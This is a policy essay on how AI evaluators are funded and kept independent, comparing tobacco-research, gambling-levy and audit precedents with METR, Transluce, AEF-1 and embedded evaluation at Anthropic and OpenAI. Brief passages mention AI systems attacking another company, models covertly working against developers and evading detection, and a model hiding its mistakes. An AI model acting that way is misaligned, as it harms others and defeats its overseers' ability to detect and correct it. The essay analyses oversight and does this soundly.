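The Council for Tobacco Research, which American cigarette companies funded, also had an advisory board of outside scientists, but the companies' lawyers bypassed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) reports that during the 1970s and 1980s, lawyers made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organizations whose work might help defend the industry in court. This came to light through internal company documents, some of which an anonymous source gave to researchers, according to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995). A legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998, and a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains.

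Philip Morris International, which was not bound by that litigation, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and pledged it $80 million a year for 12 years. *Heated tobacco products* reports that the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced they would not work with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money. The World Health Organization also refused to work with it.

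*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) draws on more than 700 items about the foundation, collected over four years. Philip Morris's pledge was conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", which largely means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which the company sells. The original agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. A 2020 revision changed this to "free from improper influence" and expressly allowed the two to exchange information.

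Legg and colleagues also describe a journal issue made up of nine papers by the foundation's staff and grantees. Both the journal's editor and the issue's guest editor had financial ties to the foundation that the journal did not disclose. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine papers.

This study looked for similarities to tactics other industries had used, so it was better suited to finding them than to testing whether the foundation's research was wrong. Switching to e-cigarettes may well help some smokers, but a body that can study only one kind of solution will produce a one-sided literature even if every paper is accurate. An AI company could do the same by endowing an institute to study only how AI speeds up medicine.

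Formally, all three organizations stood between companies and scientists. Only the Health Effects Institute had a second payer with opposing interests, and that payer had to approve its board. The foundation's president appointed its board members, who received $50,000 a year, according to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*. The institute's committees chose its studies, whereas the tobacco council's lawyers had a separate route for grants. An AI fund could close that route by publishing every grant and naming the committee that approved it.

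The 12-year pledge also did not guarantee 12 years of funding. Philip Morris and the foundation ended their agreement in 2023, about halfway through, with a final payment of $122.5 million.

### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, British gambling companies supported research and treatment for gambling harm through donations. Their licenses required a yearly contribution but set no minimum, and some companies gave as little as £1. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, prevention and research. Companies chose how much to give and which approved organization received it, so critics doubted that recipients could be independent.

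A compulsory levy replaced this system in April 2025. Companies pay the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling. Half the money goes to treatment led by the National Health Service, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, manages the research share. If the levy raises £100 million a year, as the government expected, research gets £20 million.

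Under the levy, a company can no longer pay less because it dislikes a study, although it can lobby ministers to lower the rate. The levy also makes companies with similar businesses pay similar amounts, so a generous company doesn't put itself at a disadvantage.

The levy's clearest early effect was on the organizations that had depended on the old system. GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026, and treatment charities complained that they did not know whether the new public funders would support them. Research paid for by the levy is too recent to show whether findings have changed. The levy still links researchers to the industry in one way, because the research budget grows when gamblers lose more.

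AI evaluators could face a similar transition. If a compulsory fund replaced voluntary grants, existing evaluators might lose their donors months before the fund made its first payment. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by announcing the fund's grant rules before the voluntary grants end.

### Auditors whom the company still pays

Lawmakers have more often let companies keep paying their examiners and tried to limit the conflict of interest. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, bars accounting firms from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, to public companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, although the firm can stay. A committee of independent directors hires and pays the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts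 are under review. Separate rules forbid fees that depend on the audit's result.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Public companies and brokers must fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

The evidence for these rules is uneven. Reynolds and Francis found that auditors treated their larger clients more strictly. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. Tech Policy Press therefore overstates the evidence when it claims that studies of auditing show financial incentives "systematically" biasing auditors toward management. The ban on other services may still have prevented rare disasters or improved public trust, but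 these studies give little reason to expect it to change the average audit.

The evidence for inspection is stronger. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect them and others in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment, in which repeat checks were part of the successful reform.

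Inspection plans can also leak to the firms being inspected. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits that the US audit oversight board planned to inspect. Some of those involved had come to KPMG from the board. Similarly, an AI evaluator that learned in advance which of its tests a checker would repeat could run those carefully and neglect the rest.

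The European Union applied similar rules to technology companies in Article 37 of its Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

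But the company still chooses the auditor, and in Gujarat a much shorter rotation limit did not prevent false reports. The first European audit reports appeared only in late 2024, so it is too early to tell whether these audits are accurate. It may remain hard to tell, because Article 37 does not provide for a second team to repeat a sample of each audit.

### Pooled money for AI

AI has one working fund of this kind and several proposals. They differ most in who could take the money or access away.

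| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who allocates it | Who can withdraw | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | The Frontier Model Forum | The Forum | Any donor | Whether it would fund work that hurts a member |
| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | An independent nonprofit | The same nonprofit | Any company, unless a law compels payment | Whether companies would join and stay |
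| Government institutes | The state, through taxes | Ministers set budgets, and the institute plans its tests | A government can cut funds, and a company can often refuse access | Whether findings would survive political pressure |
| Proposed compulsory verification fund | A fund administrator | An independent committee | Lawmakers | Whether enough qualified evaluators exist |

The Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropies started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the founding corporate donors. The fund pays for research proposals and does not assign evaluators to its members' new models. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum, which represents the companies, took over, even though the fund was supposed to be independent of them. The fund's founders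 could have guarded against this by naming a second independent manager in advance.

Tech Policy Press's plan would have companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a new assessment fund. For spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Because contributions are tied to spending, the fund would grow with the industry, but its income would also depend on that growth, as the gambling levy's does.

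Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum could gather the founding members and provide the first money. This might be the fastest way to begin, since the Forum already brings the companies together, but it would also let the companies set the rules before anyone else had a say. If contributions remained voluntary, a pool of five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

A trust can partly protect an organization from its funder. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million, but the board depends on Meta for later payments. Separate trustees must also consent before a board member's contract ends early. An AI company could give an evaluator several years' funding in the same way, but the protection would weaken as the money ran out.

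### Government institutes

Government institutes funded by taxpayers don't need to please a client, but they still depend on companies for access to models, and much of that access has been voluntary.

Some institutes also rely on other governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten public institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data for one of the tests, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, funding and model access needed to run it. An institute that has authority over the design but doesn't control those resources cannot repeat a test if it doubts the result.

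In February 2026, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had supported since 2025. The fund gives grants to outside researchers and does not pay for the institute's tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Even so, the institute now has to judge these companies' models while hoping that they will renew their support. It could separate its testing from its fundraising by letting another public body, such as UK Research and Innovation, receive and distribute company gifts.

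Political pressure can change what an institute works on without altering any result. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the American institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias" in models. The Commerce Department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

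Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public bodies, but an institute that ministers can redirect within weeks is unreliable as the only source of evidence on a risk they would rather not discuss. Multi-year budgets and a legal duty to publish would make it harder for ministers to suppress findings, though they could still choose what the institute studies.

### Independent verification organizations

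In 2026, American lawmakers took up the idea of an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets stated safety criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, reviews the new laws and bills:

- California will let qualified organizations earn an official designation, but no company has to use one.
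- Connecticut will approve up to five organizations for a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies.
- A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department.

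As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these measures creates a pooled fund. Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators, but companies can still look for the most lenient licensed one. Connecticut's rule makes this more tempting, because a favorable finding may help them a great deal in court.

Another federal proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026, would protect verification organizations from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. This could help small evaluators that could not survive a lawsuit from a large AI company. It would also remove the threat of being sued for careless work, which Reynolds and Francis credited with keeping accountants strict. Lawmakers could instead protect evaluators from suits by the companies they examine but leave them liable to people harmed by a careless report.

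Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund through which companies would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. An administrator in which the companies had no role would collect fees based on the expected work. An independent committee would assign each evaluation after comparing bids on expertise and security before price. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not earn more by reporting a favorable result or more failures.

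The plan would also use part of the fund to pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. An arbitrator could make binding decisions about what information a company must share. If the evaluator still lacked enough information, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding data.

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid compulsory fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. The companies cannot choose a different reviewer, but they negotiate with the agency over its deadlines whenever Congress renews the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. AI companies often want results within days, and they might also use a compulsory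 fund to bargain for speed. The body that sets the fees should therefore not negotiate test schedules with the companies that pay them.

Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or public funding for evaluators, but a compulsory fund would need legislation, and many of the bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan do not exist yet. The plan also places the fund's administrator within the body that licenses evaluators, though under separate governance. An evaluator could then depend on one institution for its license, its assignments and most of its income. It would no longer fear losing a client, but it might hesitate to criticize the institution's methods or a government that appointed the institution's leaders. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government to protect it from political changes. Keeping some independent grants available would also help, because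 an evaluator that lost favor with the fund's administrator could continue to work and publish.

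## What AI evaluators' written policies allow and forbid

No law yet makes AI companies pay into a common fund for evaluation, so each evaluator decides whose money to take. METR and Transluce are both nonprofits that have evaluated OpenAI's models. METR refuses gifts from AI companies' employees, while Transluce, which also builds tools for examining AI systems, got more than a third of its 2025 revenue from such gifts.

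### How METR came to refuse employees' gifts

METR was once open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies. It excluded senior decision makers and required that employees supply less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts, including those an employee directs through someone else.

METR's old limits excluded donations from senior decision makers, who might control its access to the next model, but did not address other employees' interest in the value of their shares. The ceiling was also high enough that an evaluator with a $10 million budget could have accepted $4.9 million from employees of the companies it assessed.

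METR's public pages do not explain why it tightened the rule. On its donation page, METR says only that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps evaluations "independent and trustworthy". It may have tightened the rule because its work has changed. METR historically measured what AI agents could do, and now also publishes assessments of the companies that build them. It has also found other supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, so a ban hurts it less than it would have hurt a new organization. But turning down donations still makes it harder for METR to pay researchers, for whom it competes with AI companies.

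METR says it "cannot accept" gifts from AI companies' employees. Its wording on funding from the companies themselves is less firm, because "has not accepted" only describes its record.

### What Transluce accepts and discloses

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows the organization to accept money from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 6 percent of Transluce's revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves.

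| Subject | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Company money | Has accepted none | May accept it, including for evaluations, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Employees' gifts | Refuses them | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue each year |
| Free use of models | Uses "significant" free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering | May accept it, and discloses it in each publication that relied on it |
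| Staff conflicts | Mitigates them where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments | Recuses anyone who works for the developer under evaluation or has a significant financial interest in it |

Transluce also refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses in the report whether it has received funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or employees of either.

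Transluce's policy sets no ceiling on employees' gifts. The 38 percent total for 2025 would have fit under METR's old limit, provided that none of the donors was a senior decision maker. It is unclear how many people gave. If the 32 percent from Anthropic employees came from one person, Transluce could lose nearly a third of its revenue when that person stopped giving, whereas losing one of 40 donors would do little harm. Publishing the number of donors and the size of the largest gift would show how much Transluce depends on any one donor, without naming anyone.

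Transluce counts donors as employees only if they work for a developer when they give. A researcher who left Anthropic on Friday and donated on Monday would not count, even if she still held all her shares. METR's public wording also refers to employees and does not specify how it treats people who have just left. A rule based on what donors own would cover recent leavers who still hold shares.

Epoch AI holds AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, while Transluce holds no shares in AI developers or other assets tied directly to their value. But relying on gifts from developers' employees can still expose an organization to changes in that value. If Anthropic's employees gave in proportion to the value of their shares, a 50 percent fall in the share price would have cut Transluce's 2025 revenue by 16 percent.

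### One gift under six policies

Suppose an Anthropic engineer offers an evaluator $2 million with no conditions. She owns Anthropic shares but has no say over who gets access to the company's models. The evaluator has $8 million in other income, so her gift would make up 20 percent of its total. The evaluator plans to test an Anthropic model in the spring.

| Evaluator | Most relevant published rule | Effect on the gift |
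|---|---|---|
| METR | No gifts by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees | METR refuses it |
| Transluce | Employees' gifts allowed, with disclosure | Transluce can accept it, and reports it in its yearly figures and alongside any findings about Anthropic |
| FAR.AI | For-profit AI developers, and charities acting for them, may supply up to 10 percent of revenue | The cap does not count a private gift |
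| Epoch AI | The website names donors of $70,000 or more | If Epoch AI accepts, the engineer's name appears |
| SecureBio | Each public report states whether SecureBio took funding for that assessment | An unrestricted gift is not funding for a particular assessment |
| Apollo Research | No pay that depends on results, and recusal for staff with a financial interest | The gift depends on no result and gives no tester a stake |

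The rules in the table mostly concern payments by companies or conflicts among staff, so a large private gift can fall outside them. The last four organizations may have other rules that would apply.

Small changes to the gift can affect whether a policy allows it. If Anthropic matched the engineer's donation, its $2 million would be about 17 percent of the evaluator's $12 million total, well above FAR.AI's cap. If she gave through a donor-advised fund, METR's ban would still apply because she would be directing the money. The ban would cover a gift from her husband's own savings only if she had directed him to make it.

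### Refusing the gift or disclosing it

Refusal is easy to understand and check. An outsider who finds an Anthropic employee among METR's donors knows that METR has broken its rule, and doesn't have to judge whether the gift was too large or the safeguards too weak. Refusal also prevents the favoritism that unconditional gifts produced in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment and that disclosure did not reliably remove. Finally, an evaluator that has never taken the money doesn't have to worry about losing it when it finishes a critical report.

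The strongest reason to accept is that the engineer, unlike her employer, cannot end a contract or withhold a model. She may be giving because her work has convinced her that outsiders should examine Anthropic more closely, and a ban would block one way for her to act on that belief. Her motives might also conflict, since a reassuring report would protect the value of her shares while an alarming one would confirm her worries.

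The money also pays for work that might not otherwise happen. To replace the 38 percent of its revenue that came from employees, Transluce would have needed 61 percent more from its other sources. It might have had to rely more heavily on a few foundations, some of which have AI wealth of their own.

An evaluator about to judge the donor's employer does better to refuse the gift if it can afford to. The public has to trust such an assessment without being able to repeat it, and readers cannot work out from a disclosure how far to discount the result. Accepting a gift and disclosing it is easier to defend for an organization that mainly builds tools others can inspect. An evaluator that does both kinds of work could accept the $2 million and leave assessments of Anthropic to others for a year or two. But there are so few qualified evaluators that this might deprive the public of a good assessment.

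A cap would be a less drastic compromise. With a cap of 10 percent of total income, an evaluator with $8 million from other sources could accept about $890,000 from the engineer and still plan its budget as if she would never give again.

### Free models as a form of funding

An evaluator whose policy bans taking money from AI companies still has a financial tie to them if it uses their models for free. METR uses its free tokens for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, and these uses raise different problems.

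Even if an evaluator paid for access to an unreleased model, the developer could still refuse it. But free tokens for writing software or analyzing data are an ordinary subsidy that the evaluator could do without.

METR calls its free tokens significant but does not give their value on its funding page. Transluce's policy requires disclosure in each publication that relied on free resources, but not a yearly total. MATS valued its access to OpenAI's products at $120,000, which shows that a total is possible.

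If an evaluator with $8 million in cash income used $1.5 million worth of free tokens, the tokens would make up about 16 percent of its combined resources, but a cap that counted only cash would not include them. The public price would overstate the tokens' value if the evaluator would have bought fewer at that price, but readers would still learn more from a rough figure than from the word "significant".

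A sensible rule would let an evaluator use a company's models for free to test them, but require it to pay for all other use and publish the value of both. Paying would leave less money for researchers. An evaluator that could not afford to pay could at least spread its free use across several companies, so that no single one could disrupt its daily work.

Companies can also gain influence through the terms of access. METR takes no company money, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. A policy on in-kind support should cover both the value of the help and what the company can demand in return.

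### Which auditors may own shares

Funding rules apply to the organization, but the people who write its reports may have their own investments. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit.

Direct equity means shares in the company itself, as opposed to a diversified fund that owns some. If a critical report lowered a company's value by 5 percent, an auditor with $500,000 of its shares would lose $25,000. If she had the same amount in a fund that kept 2 percent of its money in the company, she would lose $500.

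The proposal focuses on the lead auditor because that person has the most influence over what the team examines and how it words its conclusions. But a junior tester can decide that a strange result isn't worth reporting, and the lead auditor might never hear about it.

Some evaluators' own rules are stricter. Apollo Research and Transluce both have recusal rules that apply regardless of a person's role. Transluce's rule covers significant interests, including those held through a spouse or dependent. The policy does not define "significant", and it defines "direct equity" but does not use the term in any rule. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists holding no equity in the company under evaluation as part of independence.

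The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is therefore weaker than these evaluators' rules for junior staff, but it could still raise standards at auditing firms without such rules. A ban that covers only shares in the audited company would also let a lead auditor who owned shares in a rival profit from a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues also call for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, which would address a tie that selling shares does not remove.

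### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 was the first attempt by the AI Evaluator Forum to turn such rules into a shared standard. Three of its requirements concern independence:

- **Control (2.2).** The company that provides the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Conflict policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict of interest policy that covers its independent evaluations, and put it into practice.
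- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, such as staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

Only the first of these rules prohibits a relationship, while the other two let the evaluator decide what to accept if it has a policy and discloses its ties to readers. METR and Transluce could therefore treat the engineer's $2 million differently and both comply. The standard makes their choices easier to compare but does not determine which is better.

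The organizations that apply AEF-1 also helped write it. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which has twelve member organizations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). At least three of the seven authors named in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* worked at Transluce or METR in January 2026.

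These people know how evaluations work, and nobody else had produced a comparable standard. But evaluators also fill in the checklist themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US audit oversight board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could check whether an evaluator's answers were complete, which readers can't tell from a published checklist alone.

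The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026, goes further for embedded evaluators. It calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. It does not rule out flat fees or gifts from the companies' employees.

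The condition on other business could constrain evaluators that sell products. Transluce's policy allows it to sell products to AI developers. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher and, according to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), has taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator. If a frontier AI company became a major customer of either, the evaluator would have to give up the sales or the embedded role to meet the letter's conditions. The letter does not give a figure for "significant".

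### Gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticized the evaluators' ties to industry in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has five loopholes and describes a hypothetical evaluator whose conflicts of interest four of them would permit. The man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organization. He funds it with money from the charity of their father, who has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose both the job and future evaluations if his report were critical.

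Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. That is a narrower claim than saying AEF-1 allows the evaluator to hide them. Requirement 2.4 covers potential conflicts in general, which plainly include a job offer from the company under evaluation. This would be a fair reply to Bak-Coleman's post, though the post is dated December 3 and there has been little time to respond. But a busy evaluator may treat the checklist as the whole duty, so a missing prompt still matters.

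**Recent jobs and job offers.** The criticism is well founded here. The prompt covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, so it misses someone who left last month or hopes to join next month. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one of his examples, an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, which suggests that METR revealed them although the prompt did not require it.

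In another example, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model. A four-year disclosure period would cover such cases with little burden. Recusing everyone with a recent tie would be much harder in a field that recruits from AI companies, but someone negotiating for a job with a company should not help evaluate it.

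**Control by competitors.** Requirement 2.2 mentions only the company that provides the system. Anthropic could therefore control an evaluator of OpenAI's models without breaching the requirement, though the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. As he acknowledges, an investment does not establish control, and the public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

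Medical guidelines offer a precedent for restricting ties to competitors. Under American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules, panel members with ties to a company whose product competes with the one being considered can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. The Forum's September letter partly covers ties to competitors for embedded evaluators, because it bars ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general. It would not necessarily exclude an evaluator in which a rival of the AI company being evaluated held a small stake.

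**Family ties.** In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case, the evaluator gives his shares to his sister. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, and its minimum rule for recusal covers interests held through spouses, their equivalents and dependents, but not through an adult sister. Evaluation organizations could ask staff to report any stake they know a close relative holds, though they could not reasonably investigate every relative's finances. They should also ask about shares that staff have recently given away, since otherwise the evaluator would no longer have to disclose his conflict after giving the shares to his sister.

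An evaluator that fears losing access to a company's models may soften a report even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. Requirement 2.2 concerns control that the company has exercised, so it does not clearly cover this fear. Disclosure wouldn't help much, because nearly every evaluator that needs access to unreleased models has the same incentive.

No standard for evaluators can fully solve this, because companies decide which evaluators to admit, but the contract between company and evaluator can help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends terms that protect the evaluator's independence, and notes that rotating evaluators can reduce familiarity and the risk of capture. An evaluator would have less reason to please the company if its term were fixed and the company could not renew it, and even less if the company also had to give public reasons for ending access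 early.

**Donors' stakes.** The father in Bak-Coleman's example invests in the company and funds its evaluation through his charity. He is not the system provider, so requirement 2.2 does not apply to him. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, but readers who learn that an evaluator depends on a charity still won't know what the charity's founder owns.

METR's and Transluce's rules on gifts from AI companies' employees leave a similar gap because they don't cover outside investors. If the $2 million came from an early investor in Anthropic who had never worked there, METR's ban would not stop it and Transluce's yearly figures for employees would not include it, even though the investor might own far more of Anthropic than the engineer does. Evaluators could close the gap by asking anyone who gives more than a set amount, such as $100,000, to declare holdings in AI companies,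 and by publishing the answer with the donor's name.

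## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while a company is still training it or using it internally. It cited an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain if companies accepted the argument, as several did that month.

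### The September pledges

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company will give embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

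Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because a company could keep it by hiring an outsider to test a finished model, without showing anyone how it trained that model. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's later program plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's pledge.

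On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which more than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides its rules on ownership, other business and payment, the letter calls on companies to:

- embed several evaluation organizations and let them share where they disagree with one another or with company staff;
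- let evaluators speak directly to the company's board;
- redact reports only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety;
- refrain from retaliating against evaluators for unflattering findings, and fund them in a way that gives them confidence the money will continue;
- give evaluators the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

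Some of the signers work for evaluators, including Transluce, METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. Those employees know what the job requires, but these conditions would also favor their employers over consulting firms that do other business with AI companies.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

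One billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year. That would pay for 400 evaluators if each cost a made-up $500,000 a year to employ and equip. The whole field has only a few hundred specialists, so a large firm could add capacity that nonprofits would take years to build. But the sums are expected investments, not fees that Anthropic has promised to pay Accenture.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group that helps other businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced the group along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

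These ties could affect an evaluation in opposite ways. As a large customer, Accenture has some bargaining power and could threaten to move its programmers to a rival's tool if Anthropic obstructed the evaluation. But Accenture also earns more when its clients trust Claude. If Faculty found that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes when it handles company accounts, publishing the finding would alarm the clients Accenture's consultants are helping to adopt Claude.

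The open letter would exclude evaluators that have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. That would exclude Accenture on any ordinary reading of "significant". Giving the work to Faculty could reduce the conflict of interest, but only if Faculty's managers have no stake in Accenture's sales of Claude services and nobody responsible for those sales can edit Faculty's reports.

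Accenture is less vulnerable than a nonprofit in one respect, because it has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic's evaluation work. But DeAngelo's argument about future fees still applies. A firm that spends $1 billion to build capacity needs years of later work to recover the money, and few companies develop frontier models.

### Why Anthropic pays directly

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

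Waiting for a public system could have meant years without embedded evaluators on this scale, so direct payment is defensible as a temporary measure. But the lack of a fund does not explain why Anthropic chose a business partner. Anthropic also could have given up some control without waiting for a law, by paying several years' fees into a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, or by letting an outside panel choose the evaluator. Setting an end date for direct payment would make it easier to believe the arrangement is temporary.

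### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

METR does not take payment from AI companies, so Anthropic's support for it is in kind. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. However, Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides whether a passage falls within one. METR could therefore be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it.

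Anthropic listed SecureBio as another of its evaluators in the same announcement. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, so Anthropic might be paying it. SecureBio's public reports should disclose any payment.

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can hardly avoid operational dependence, because it works in the company's offices and on the company's systems. Written guarantees about how long the evaluator may stay, and what happens to its notes if it has to leave, could limit this dependence.

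### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On September 22, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One gives the company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a long one could keep bad news from the public until after a model's release.

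OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table gives the main terms. All four can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports |
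| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
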